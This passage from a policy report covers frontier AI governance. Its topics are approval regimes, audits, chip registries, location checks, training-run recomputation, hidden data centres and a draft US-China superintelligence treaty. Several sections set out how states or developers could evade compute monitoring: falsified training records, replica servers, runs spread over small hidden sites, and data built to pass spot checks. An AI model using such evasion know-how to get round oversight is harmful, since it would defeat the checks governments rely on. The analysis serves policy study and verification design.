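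The cost of compliance may also protect large companies from new competitors. In an interview with Hendrix, *An FDA for AI?* (2023), Stein cited an estimate that the EU's lighter rules would add less than 2% to costs for the riskiest models, though he did not say which costs. Dunlop replied that expensive data and computing already keep small companies out, and noted that the European Medicines Agency has an office to help small firms and may reduce their fees.

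A threshold of $100 million in yearly training costs would spare most start-ups, but it would not help a company about to cross it. Grabowski and Vernon also found that drug innovation did become more concentrated. Critics who fear concentration still have to answer Carpenter and Ezell's suggestion that approval may work best in an industry with only a few firms.

Regulatory capture would be a particular danger because so many of the experts work for the AI companies. The AI Now Institute adds that an AI regulator, unlike a drug regulator, would probably need to rent computing power for its tests from Amazon, Microsoft or Google, whose AI products it would have to judge.

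OpenAI would have each large developer hire an independent auditor every year. ARI wants government examiners to do the audits at first, with a team that supervises developers continuously, as the Federal Reserve does with the largest banks. If enough qualified private auditors emerged, a developer could eventually choose one for each type of risk, and the government would assign a second, which would have less reason to please the company. Only the government would still decide whether a developer's safety rules were good enough.

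In the United States, a regulator would also have to defend its decisions in court. In 2024 the Supreme Court ended courts' practice of deferring to agencies' reasonable readings of unclear laws. Developers might argue that some rules on what a model may produce violate freedom of speech. The AI Now Institute therefore advises Congress to state an agency's powers explicitly.

### What governments can stop now

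Governments already have several ways to examine frontier models or influence their release, but few give them a veto.

| Arrangement | Basis for outside scrutiny | Can a government stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| Testing by CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute | The developer's agreement | No |
| American restrictions since June 2026 | The administration's decision | Yes, in practice |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission's legal powers | It can restrict or withdraw a model, but developers need no prior approval |
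| California, New York and Illinois laws | Safety rules that developers write and publish | No |
| White House accord of September 2026 | An external auditor | No |
| Embedded evaluators | The developer's invitation | No |

American and British officials test some models before release, with the developers' permission. The officials have to find any danger themselves, as Dunlop told Hendrix in 2023 about the British institute, whereas a drug company has to show that its product is safe. Voluntary access also depends on politics, as the American block on the British institute showed.

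In June 2026 the same administration effectively restricted the deployment of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 for a time, according to ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*. ARI calls this licensing in all but name. Two months later ARI wrote that the administration was regularly preventing releases "based on unspecified criteria". ARI is campaigning for a law with clear rules, so it has an interest in making the present arrangement look arbitrary. But if its account is right, the United States tests models under a process that cannot block their release, and separately blocks releases without publishing the tests a model must pass. Approval regulation requires published tests tied to the power to block a release, because a developer that does not know what evidence would win approval has little reason to produce it.

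The European Union has the clearest legal power. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, order a company to restrict or withdraw it from the EU market, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Withdrawal cannot recover weights that people have already downloaded. Developers must notify the Commission about models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, in some cases before training ends, but they can release a model without approval, so the Commission has to find a reason to act. It therefore has more power than American drug officials had before 1938 but less than the FDA has had since 1962.

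The state laws require large developers to publish frameworks describing how they manage severe risks. California's took effect in January 2026, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. ARI says that no law anywhere yet requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate, and that each of the three leading developers has retreated from or worked around its own commitments in the past two years. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for a violation. The fine alone would not deter a company that could earn an extra $50 million by breaking its own framework to release a model early, even if the state were certain to impose it.

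OpenAI wants Congress to build on these laws and then override state rules on the same risks. ARI would let federal law override state rules only within a narrow area, and only if the federal standards were strong. OpenAI's plan would make testing mandatory nationwide and prevent states from adding their own veto.

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the accord provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. It is voluntary and has no legal force. If the companies choose and pay their auditors, the auditors will have the same conflict of interest that weakened private drug testing.

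On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his company to letting outside evaluators work inside it, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to the Indian news agency ANI. Evaluators who are present during training could watch for repeated or unreported tests and for dangerous internal use, which a review just before release would miss. American inspectors were also permanently stationed at the Votkinsk missile factory, but a treaty protected their access. Unless a law guarantees the evaluators' access and empowers a regulator to act on their reports, the company would still decide whether to release the model.

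## Accounting for chips and training runs, 2023 to 2026

A regulator can hold back a dangerous model only if it knows someone is training it. A company that wants to sell in a market has a reason to inform the regulator there, but a government with a secret project does not. Since 2023, researchers have therefore looked for ways to check from outside how many AI chips a country or company has and what those chips are computing.

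### Why count chips

Developers also need data and algorithms, but people can copy both without leaving anything to count. Large amounts of compute are harder to hide, and the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) gives this as one reason to monitor it. Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that governments can restrict access to chips.

Chips are in one respect easier to account for than plutonium, because they are separate objects with serial numbers. None is lost as powder stuck in a pipe, so the inventory should match the records exactly. But a chip can be used for forbidden work without leaving its rack, whereas plutonium still in storage cannot be in a bomb, so inspectors have to check how chips are used as well as where they are.

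Training also leaves no residue like the uranium particles that revealed undeclared nuclear work in Iran and Syria. A chip gives off heat while it runs, but inspectors cannot swab it afterwards to learn what it computed.

### An equivalent of the significant quantity

For AI, the equivalent of the IAEA's 8 kg of plutonium would be enough chips to complete a forbidden training run.

Nvidia's widely used H100 chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second, but chips spend part of their time waiting for data. If one averages 40% of that speed, it completes about 3.5 × 10^21 operations in 100 days. At that rate, a training run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 29,000 such chips for 100 days.

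Unlike the 8 kg figure, the number of chips needed depends on how long a cheating developer is willing to wait. The run takes 290 days with 10,000 chips and 29 days with 100,000. Inspectors who visited a large site once a month could miss an entire run, and the developer might have copied the weights before they returned. A useful detection goal would have to be days or weeks, shorter than the month the IAEA allows for plutonium.

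The number of chips also depends on the limit a rule sets. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares draft agreements that would ban training runs above limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. Reaching those limits in 100 days would take between 290 and 290,000 chips.

### Sampling the declared chips

Inspectors could use the IAEA's sampling rule to calculate how many chips to check. If an operator declares 100,000 chips and 1,000 of them are missing, inspectors who want a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip need to check 100,000 × (1 − 0.05^(1/1000)), or about 300 chips. For a national list of 5 million chips with 29,000 missing, they need to check about 520. The sample stays small because its size depends mainly on the share of chips missing, so checking a list would cost little compared with the chips on it.

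Compiling an accurate list is harder. A 1% error in a national count of 5 million chips is 50,000 chips, more than enough for a training run of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. As with nuclear containers, sampling the list would not reveal chips left off it.

Errors of that size could arise innocently. Chips pass through distributors and resellers, sit in warehouses and break. A study of 1,056 chips at an American supercomputing centre found that staff replaced about 0.45% of them a year. At that rate, a country with 5 million chips would replace 22,500 a year, more than three-quarters of the 29,000 in the example. Inspectors would therefore have to verify scrapped chips as well as working ones.

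The world's chips are much less well documented than its declared plutonium. Epoch AI, a research group, traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips in its count to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten, who use these figures, think researchers could trace many of the others, which would leave on the order of a million untraced. Many of those may belong to ordinary businesses, but a million chips like the one in the example could carry out 34 runs of 10^26 FLOP at the same time.

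### Registries, location checks and visits

A chip registry would give each chip an identity at the factory and then record every sale, installation and disposal. Ansari expects this to take engineering work but no fundamental research. The registry would help most with new chips, because TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all advanced chips and could report them from the factory. Owners would have to declare the chips they already had. Inspectors could compare those declarations with old production and sales records, much as nuclear inspectors compared South Africa's declarations with the records of its enrichment plant.

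The United States already has a reason to track advanced chips, because it restricts their export to China and other countries. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) assesses ten methods that the United States could introduce within about a year.

One of these methods uses the speed of light to limit how far away a chip can be. A trusted server sends a coded challenge to the chip, which answers using a secret key that no other chip has. Light travels about 300 km in a thousandth of a second. If the answer arrives within four thousandths of a second, the chip is at most 600 km away, because the signal has to travel both ways. A slow answer is less informative because the network may have caused the delay.

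Engineers have built a rough prototype of a location check for the H100, and Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing its own version. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates that the software would cost under $1 million and the servers up to $12.5 million a year, which is very little compared with the value of the chips. The method cannot locate a chip in a crate or a warehouse, and a determined state might be able to fool it. In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved the Chip Security Act, a bill that would require location checks on exported AI chips.

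Officials could also pick serial numbers at random and tell the owners to send those chips to a nearby American embassy within a day or two. Nobody has yet used this method to enforce export controls. Avellar and Grunewald argue that it would add only a small fraction to the number of chips that owners already swap out, which is true of large fleets. But an owner of 100,000 chips, who replaces about 450 a year, would have to send in another 300 to give officials a 95% chance of detecting a loss of 1,000.

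Inspectors need no new technology to visit a data centre and compare serial numbers with the records. Avellar and Grunewald rate such visits as highly effective but too expensive for routine use. Inspectors also have to confirm that the machines are real. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to Super Micro, a server manufacturer, with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The indictment alleges that the men presented non-working replicas in place of servers that had already been shipped. The alleged scheme resembles Vitarine's substitution of drug samples.

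Remote video inspections cost less than visits but are easier to fake. Neither reveals who is using the chips, because customers can rent computing power over the internet from another country. To bill customers, cloud companies already record how many chips each one uses and for how long. They could also check customers' identities more thoroughly, but a customer who spreads work across several companies would be harder to notice unless those companies shared their records.

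### Reconstructing a training run

Once inspectors have located the chips, they still need to know what the chips are doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification. One uses security features inside the chips. Two use external devices, with one tapping the network between chips and the other using sensors such as power meters. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence agencies.

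The earlier *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes using records from the chips. Software on each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights held in the chip's memory, and the developer would keep detailed records of every training run. Inspectors would retrieve snapshots from a random selection of chips and ask the developer to show which declared run produced each one.

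The developer could invent those records, so inspectors recompute parts of the run. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps. Inspectors can start from the weights recorded at one point, repeat the next steps using the code and data for that stretch, and check whether they get the next recorded weights.

Inspectors can check a training run by recomputing a random sample of it. Suppose a developer divides the records of a 10^26 FLOP run into 1,000 segments, and inspectors recompute ten of them at random. That takes 10^24 FLOP, or 2,900 chips for ten days. If the developer falsified 100 segments, the inspectors have a 65% chance of picking at least one. If the developer falsified only ten, the chance falls to about 10%.

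This method is still at the research stage. According to Ansari, Shavit left efficient protocols with proven security to future work. Baker and colleagues still list as unsolved the problem of recognising data and code designed to pass a partial recomputation. Chips can also produce slightly different results when they repeat the same work, so inspectors need to allow some margin, as nuclear inspectors do when they weigh plutonium.

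### Power meters and network taps

Recomputation can confirm that a declared run took place as described, but the chips might also have done undeclared work. Inspectors could therefore draw up a balance like the one for nuclear material, comparing the work the developer declared with the work the chips did.

A site with 100,000 of the chips in the example can perform about 3.5 × 10^26 operations in 100 days. If inspectors can estimate its output only to within 10%, they could miss up to 3.5 × 10^25 operations. That is the output of 10,000 chips, which could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 290 days. Large reprocessing plants pose the same problem, because a small percentage error can hide a significant quantity.

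Power meters offer one way to estimate how much computing a site has done. Most large sites already have them, so governments could use them now for rough checks. But a climate simulation can draw as much electricity as a training run, and Ansari found no published study of how often power readings would raise false alarms.

Software that combines power readings with other measurements has identified AI training with 95% accuracy, though only where nobody was trying to disguise it. If it were right 95% of the time about both forbidden and permitted jobs, and 100 of 10,000 jobs were forbidden, it would correctly flag 95 forbidden jobs and wrongly flag 495 permitted ones. Only about one alarm in six would be correct. Inspectors could use such alarms to decide where to look more closely, but a single alarm would hardly justify accusing a government.

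Network taps would provide more detail. During a large run, thousands of chips constantly exchange data, and a tap on the cables could check whether the traffic matches the declared work. Both sides would first have to examine the tap to make sure it neither leaks secrets nor fails to report violations. Engineers could add taps to existing data centres, but researchers still have to develop reliable ways of interpreting the traffic.

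*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, says that intense effort could produce devices outside the chips within months, but that adding new features inside the chips would take years. A rival would also struggle to trust those features, because nobody can examine the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop such features and another four years for chips containing them to become widespread, a total of five and a half to eight years.

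No device will be completely tamper-proof against a state. Ansari argues that it is enough for tampering to leave evidence, which is also the purpose of the IAEA's seals.

### A data centre that both sides trust

Recomputing a training run requires access to the developer's code, data and weights, which are among its most valuable secrets. Shavit proposed doing this on a cluster of computers that both sides trust. Harack and colleagues extended the idea to a neutral data centre that the parties to an agreement would build and guard together.

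Their scheme relies on cryptographic commitments. A commitment is a short string of characters computed from a file. Nobody can reconstruct the file from the string, but any change to the file produces a different string.

First, devices in the developer's data centre compute strings, called commitments, from the code, data and weights that pass through its network, and give the other side only these strings. Later the developer loads the files into the neutral data centre. A program there recomputes the strings to confirm that the files are the same, then tests whether the run broke the rules, and only the results leave the building. The other side can also keep its tests secret, so the developer cannot prepare a model to pass them.

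The scheme resembles the methods for checking a warhead without revealing its design, and as with those methods, both sides would have to trust the equipment. They would also have to decide where to put the building, since the host could seize it. The consultants of 1946 recognised the same risk with nuclear plants.

Some AI chips already support confidential computing, which can do part of this work. It processes data in a sealed part of the chip that even the machine's owner cannot read, and certifies which program ran. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative considers it usable today, on a limited scale, for computations that are not very sensitive. Ansari points out that current versions do not cover many chips working together, as a frontier training run requires.

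Harack and colleagues conclude that governments could not verify rules on computation in data centres today but could after five years of serious effort. They deliberately make pessimistic assumptions, for instance that developers will be able to spread training over many sites and that militaries will use AI for secret work. Their estimate still depends on devices that nobody has built at this scale or tested against a determined government. They expect verification of AI in weapons and other mobile devices to remain limited even after five years.

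### Hidden data centres and informants

None of this equipment can monitor a data centre that inspectors don't know about. Koopmanschap and Barten divide verification into three tasks: monitoring known chips, tracking new ones and finding hidden ones. They conclude that, as the compute needed for a violation falls, finding hidden chips will be the first of these tasks to become impossible. The table shows their assessment alongside the time each site would need for a run of 10^26 FLOP.

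| Chips at the site | Time for the run | How easily outsiders could find the site |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 29 days | Difficult to hide, though not impossible |
| 10,000 | 290 days | Mostly detectable by satellite, unless the owner is hiding it |
| 1,000 | 8 years | Hard to tell from an ordinary commercial building |
| 100 | 79 years | No distinctive outward feature |

At present, any single site small enough to escape satellite detection is therefore also too slow for a training run of this size. The evidence for the detection threshold is thin, because it comes from one study. That study correctly identified every data centre in its sample that drew more than 10 megawatts, about the consumption of 10,000 H100s, but missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites.

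Informants could fill some of the gap. They exposed Biopreparat and Ranbaxy, and a reporting channel needs no new technology. Suppose each person who knows about a secret project has a 0.1% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. A project known to 1,000 people then has a 63% chance of being reported within the year, and one known to 100 people has about a 10% chance.

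Inspectors can interview staff and look for contradictions, but Baker and colleagues caution that the value of interviews depends on how well people lie. If each of the six verification layers had an independent 30% chance of detecting a violation, together they would have an 88% chance. A hidden site would have no devices to read, leaving only the three layers that rely on people, which together would have a 66% chance. The true chance may be much lower, because people who share the same loyalties or fears do not decide independently.

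### Lessons from nuclear verification

Two years before the six-layer proposal, Baker used the history of nuclear verification to judge how hard it would be to check AI chips. Baker found no known major failure in the strongest nuclear verification systems and concluded that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable problems would be no worse than those that nuclear inspectors had managed. For example, companies might object to revealing where their data centres are, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their missile bases were. Baker roughly calculated that direct inspection costs would be similar to those of nuclear safeguards or lower.

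The conclusion depends on researchers developing affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets, and on governments setting up a limited inspection system that they could quickly expand. Three years later, Ansari still places the most important chip-based methods at the research stage, and no government has created such a system. Iran's case also shows that even the strongest nuclear inspection system works only while the inspected state allows it.

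Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, looks for an AI equivalent of each of 24 tools that the IAEA uses. She considers how technically difficult each would be, whether it needs international cooperation, who would be willing to adopt it and how soon. She discusses three in detail.

| IAEA tool | Possible AI equivalent | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| Database of public information | Public collection of news, papers, patents and chip shipments | High |
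| Voluntary reports by states | Extra disclosures by developers, such as incidents and audits | Medium |
| Itemised list of nuclear material at a plant | Confidential list of all the hardware in a data centre | Low |

The ratings mostly reflect how much permission each tool requires. Anyone can collect public information, and Epoch AI's work on chip ownership already does part of what Krawec proposes. Companies could easily write hardware lists, but these rate low because no international body exists to demand them. Inspectors need such a list before they can sample anything. Public information and voluntary reports could help them notice contradictions in the list, but a developer that left something off it would also leave it out of its voluntary reports.

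### What chip accounting can miss

Better algorithms are the most serious threat to chip accounting. If developers halved the compute needed for a given capability every year, a capability that now takes 29,000 chips would take about 3,600 after three years, and a cluster of that size is well below what satellites can reliably detect. Governments could lower the limit on training runs to match, but they would then have to monitor many more sites.

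Developers might also spread a run over many small sites. A run that needs 29,000 chips could in principle use 29 sites with 1,000 each. According to Ansari, start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters, or weights, on computers on different continents connected at ordinary internet speeds. Those models are far smaller than frontier models, so they are weak evidence that a frontier run could be spread out this way. Spreading out also gives investigators more to notice, because every extra site needs electricity, equipment and staff. A registry that tracked every new chip would still limit the total number of chips across the sites.

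A limit on training runs also does not cover the computation that developers use after training, to run a model for longer or to modify it with relatively little computation. Much of this work runs on the same chips that serve ordinary customers, so inspectors would have difficulty distinguishing permitted from forbidden work by metering power. They would need to know more about what the model was doing, which brings back the problem of protecting secrets.

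Counting chips also cannot recover weights that somebody has already copied. It would still help somewhat after a theft, because a thief with few chips could run only a few copies at once, but its main purpose has to be catching a forbidden training run before it finishes.

### Monitoring research

Better algorithms weaken every limit on chips, so some proposals would restrict research on algorithms. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 measures that could help governments check whether others were keeping to such restrictions. The paper leaves open which research governments should forbid. Scher has helped draft an international agreement to prevent superintelligence.

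Research is much easier to hide than a large training run. Scher cites an estimate that developers worked out about half of the innovations in two major models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing power than eight H100s provide. Each such innovation took around 10^21 FLOP in total, which eight of the chips in the example could complete in less than four days. Scher knows of no method that could find every cluster of that size.

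Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need more chips to test them. Inspectors could therefore review the code of every large declared run for unfamiliar methods. A secret team might develop a new algorithm on a few chips, but using it on a large monitored cluster would risk exposure.

Governments could also require leading laboratories to register their research plans in advance, as drug companies register trials. Inspectors could work inside the laboratories full time, as regulators have done at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. AI tools could screen a laboratory's code and report only suspected violations, which would protect most of its secrets. Inspectors would need to confirm that the tools had examined all the code and had not been tricked.

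Scher considers whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence work ready to use. One model is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's reward scheme, which gives informants 10–30% of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Most methods for detecting forbidden research from how chips are used still need substantial development.

Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people matter to frontier research, few enough for a government to monitor. Scher's speculative estimate is that making the research illegal would reduce the effort spent on it to 1–10% of its previous level. But the measures include monitoring software on researchers' computers, lie detectors and sting operations, and Scher warns that governments could misuse some of them for political repression. The consultants of 1946 had already listed keeping track of scientists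 as a drawback of nuclear inspection.

AI companies are also trying to automate their own research. If they succeed, a secret project could replace most of its scientists with copies of a model, leaving far fewer people who could be interviewed or come forward. If only ten people knew about the project, the chance of exposure in the earlier example would fall to 1% a year.

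## A verified agreement between the United States and China, 2025 to 2026

Most of the methods for counting chips and checking training runs work only if a government lets outsiders use them on its territory. Most frontier developers are in the United States and China, so each country would have to open some of its data centres to the other, or to a body that both trust. How much access each would have to give depends on what they promise each other.

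### Four possible bargains

| Bargain | What each side would promise | What the other side would have to check |
|---|---|---|
| Incident warnings | To report dangerous AI failures promptly | Whether it is concealing a failure |
| Notice of large training runs | To declare runs above a set size in advance | Whether the list of runs is complete |
| Pacing of automated research | To limit how fast AI systems develop their successors | What models are doing inside laboratories |
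| Ban on superintelligence | To stop large training runs and some research | Training runs, small groups of chips, researchers and other countries |

Warnings about incidents need the least verification. A government that conceals a failure avoids some embarrassment but gains little else, and other countries may notice a failure that spreads abroad.

In the pact that Daley imagines, the United States and China would notify each other of training runs. Both could keep developing AI, but neither would be surprised by the other's next model. A government that hid a run would gain the advantage of surprise, which the agreement was meant to prevent, so it would have more reason to cheat than under a system of warnings.

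Pacing would be harder to check, because counting chips doesn't show whether a model is being used for research or to serve customers. The two governments would also have to agree on when to slow down. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning research group in Washington, suggests that they first define a "genuine security threat" that would require slowing down, and set up a working group to compare how each uses tests and restrictions. That order makes sense, because nobody can verify compliance with a duty to slow down until the parties agree on what triggers it.

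### A draft treaty against superintelligence

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival, have written the most detailed proposal for a ban. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains draft articles with commentary. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), also proposed a moratorium and borrowed from the nuclear and chemical treaties.

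The MIRI draft would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP, less than a third of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3. Existing models could receive at most 10^23 FLOP of further training, since nobody can recall weights that are already public.

For a medium-sized training run, between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer would have to report its plans in advance and show inspectors all the code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, so an American company would need a Chinese official's signature, and vice versa. Smaller runs would need no permission.

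Within 120 days, each country would have to move every group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s into declared, monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would be affected. An unmonitored group of 16 H100s running at 40% of full speed would take 18 days to complete 10^22 FLOP and about five years to reach the main limit of 10^24.

That protection would weaken as algorithms improved. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. After three years at that rate, a capability that now takes 16 chips five years to reach would take them about 67 days. The draft therefore also restricts research on better methods, which is much harder to monitor than large training runs.

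The draft treats unauthorised development beyond the training limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so inspectors would not have to prove what a developer intended.

Finding hidden chips would be the weakest part of the system. A set of 290 chips could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in 100 days. Those chips would draw roughly 0.3 megawatts, far below the 10 megawatts at which satellites have reliably identified data centres, and would make up 0.03% of the million or so chips that researchers might be unable to trace. The draft relies on sales records, intelligence agencies and whistleblowers to find hidden chips.

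The low limit makes this weakness less serious. With today's methods, a hidden run slightly above 10^24 FLOP would produce a model less capable than those already on sale. Matching a 10^26 FLOP run in the same time would require hiding a hundred times as many chips. But this margin of safety depends on the research restrictions working.

An Executive Council, at first made up of only the United States and China, would govern the agreement and approve challenge inspections. Article III requires the council's decisions to be unanimous. Taken alone, that article would let either government block an inspection of its own sites, a power the Soviet delegates wanted in 1958. The draft also encourages both governments to keep gathering evidence independently.

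A government could also comply for years and then expel the inspectors. Because the draft lets countries keep their chips, a country with 100,000 chips could then complete a 10^26 FLOP run in 29 days. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that destroying the chips and the factories that make them would give the rest of the world much more time, perhaps a decade or longer. They chose to let countries keep the chips so that people could continue using existing AI. Gathering the chips at a few known sites would make it easier for other countries to watch them and, if necessary, disable them.

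### Countries outside the agreement

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the rules elsewhere, they expect another developer to catch up within a couple of years.

Members would stop selling AI chips and chip-making equipment to non-members, and could impose sanctions on a country that pursued superintelligence. If these measures failed, they could disrupt the country's project by other means. Every member would have to help with reasonable measures of this kind, or at least not impede them. Taiwan, whose factories make most AI chips, could accept inspection through a side agreement, as it already does for its nuclear plants.

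The Non-Proliferation Treaty survived even though India, Pakistan and Israel stayed outside it and built nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues argue that a single country's success in building superintelligence would be as dangerous as a large nuclear war, so their proposed rules for non-members are much harsher than that treaty's. But a ban on chip sales would do little to stop a country that had a large stock or could make its own. The AI treaty would then depend on its members' willingness to threaten or use force.

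The MIRI researchers concede that their agreement would give up the American lead, risk exposing secrets and impose costs on industry. They also say the political will for it doesn't exist, and suggest starting with confidence-building and transparency.

### How verification problems feed one another

Even if the political will existed, better monitoring might not bring an agreement closer. Daley argues that attempts to solve one verification problem can make others worse.

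To check a training run, inspectors might look at how many chips a site has, how they are connected and what they are computing. The same checks could also show them how quickly the country can assemble computing power and how its best laboratory works. Coe and Vaynman described this conflict between detection and espionage in arms control. A government that fears spying will limit access, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement can then cite that doubt to demand stricter verification, which requires more access and revives the fear of spying.

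In the debate over whether countries could hide nuclear tests in underground cavities, opponents of a test ban assumed that the geology and construction would favour a cheating country, while supporters stressed the difficulty of the work and the consequences of getting caught. Daley expects similar arguments over how small a hidden AI run inspectors must be able to detect and how quickly they must detect it.

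AI could speed up this cycle because the software that finds violations can also find secrets. A series of reports that a laboratory is complying might reveal how often it runs experiments. Governments also have to consider what a rival's future software could learn from the data they hand over today.

Suppose deterring violations requires a 60% chance of detecting them, but the most access a government will grant gives inspectors a 50% chance. New software raises this to 60% with the same access. But the government realises the software also exposes more of its secrets, so it cuts access until the chance falls back to 50%. If opponents of the agreement in the other country then persuade their government to demand 70%, the two sides are further apart than before the software existed.

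Daley's main remedy is a requirement he calls filterability. Inspectors' equipment should separate the answer to the compliance question from all other information, and the inspected country should be able to confirm what the equipment collected, kept and disclosed. He cites research that reduced leaks of this other information in six limited tasks, but says it remains conjecture that this would work against a hostile state.

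He also proposes that experts test claims about possible cheating before politicians argue over them. The two sides would agree in advance on which kinds of cheating to test for, disclose who funded the tests and have others repeat them. A panel with security clearance could handle sensitive work and publish its conclusions without revealing how to cheat. Seismologists tested equipment together in this way before the 1996 test-ban treaty, but their work took two decades. Tests for AI would need short cycles and could begin unofficially.

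Monitoring would have to be continuous, and disputes over access would have to end quickly, to give warning before a forbidden training run is finished. The parties would agree in advance on penalties, such as extra inspections or loss of access to each other's markets.

Daley expects these measures to slow the cycle rather than end it. The nuclear record is somewhat more encouraging. The Soviet Union eventually accepted American inspectors, though this required both a political change in Moscow and inspections that revealed less.

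His argument also depends on neither side expecting a small, temporary lead to become a lasting monopoly. If a lead could become permanent, the country behind would welcome warnings, but the country ahead would have little reason to give them. MIRI's researchers start from the belief that superintelligence would kill everyone, including its builders. A government that shared this belief would have no reason to cheat. But neither government can be sure what the other believes, so even two frightened governments would want some verification.

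### The case against slowing down

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei called for slower development of the most advanced AI. Altman and Elon Musk endorsed the idea, according to Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026). But Amodei also argued that if American companies slowed down by more than their lead, Chinese projects would overtake them. He wanted democracies to keep as large a lead as possible so that they would have time to be careful.

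At the September summit in Washington, President Trump instead treated the US lead in AI as a reason not to slow down. He said the lead was "at least a year, maybe a year and a half" and that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

If the American lead is 12 months and American companies halve their pace while Chinese companies do not, the lead shrinks by six months a year and disappears after two years. If both sides halve their pace, neither gains on the other. If China promised to halve its pace but secretly continued at full speed, and the United States found out after four months, it would have lost two months of its 12-month lead, which its government could tolerate.

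Automated research could make the same delay matter far more. If the secret programme progressed at five times the normal pace, it would gain 18 months on the United States in those four months. An agreement on pacing is therefore easiest to verify adequately before AI can greatly speed up its own development.

In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead over China would make them comfortable with slowing down, and none had a clear answer. Tests had put Chinese models behind American ones throughout the previous year, yet commentators kept describing China as catching up. Qian concludes that "get ahead first" could become a permanent reason not to regulate the pace of AI development. This is a good objection to waiting for a larger lead, although a government can reasonably fear secret progress that public tests don't measure.

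Chinese leaders have spoken more favourably about restraint. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, who warned in 2025 against "reckless competition among countries". MIRI wants a treaty, so it has an interest in finding such signals. Ding also described AI as a potential treasure cave. A general call for rules does not commit China to developing AI more slowly.

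China also has reasons to reject a slowdown. Equal limits would keep China behind the United States, and Amodei's version would combine them with efforts to widen the American lead. On 16 November the U.S. Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). Molotov had similarly dismissed the Baruch Plan as a way to preserve an American monopoly.

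### Spies and sabotage instead of inspectors

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, proposed another approach with former Google chief Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer. Their *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Each great power's intelligence services would watch its rivals' AI projects. If a project seemed close to giving one power dominance, another could sabotage it, first by cyberattack and, as a last resort, by bombing data centres. Because governments would expect this, none would try to gain dominance.

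Deterrence of this kind needs no treaty or inspectors. It also avoids Iklé's problem of a government that detects a breach and does nothing, provided the threat is believable. The MIRI draft relies partly on the same threat, since it would gather chips where other countries could disable them.

A false alarm could start a war. If an intelligence service watched 20 large data centres, and each had an independent 2% chance a year of causing a false alarm, there would be a 33% chance of at least one in any given year. Inspectors could visit the site and settle the question before anyone attacked it. An attack would also be useless if the developer had already copied the model's weights elsewhere. After the strikes on Iran, inspectors could no longer establish where its enriched uranium was, and weights are much easier to move than uranium.

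MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, also reject an arms-control treaty. They want officials and technical experts to exchange good practice on shared risks instead, such as cyberattacks and unreliable systems, and to leave export controls out of the discussion. Such an exchange would need little verification because it would impose no limits.

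### What the two governments have agreed

In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi stated that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons (Sullivan, 2026, *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*). Experts from both countries have also held unofficial talks on loss of control, cyberattacks and confidence-building measures, according to Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing.

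In May 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to start a new round of official talks on AI safety. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, Chow (2026) reported that former American officials welcomed this because the talks could reveal China's advances and vulnerabilities. For the same reason, Beijing might fear the talks, and fear inspections even more.

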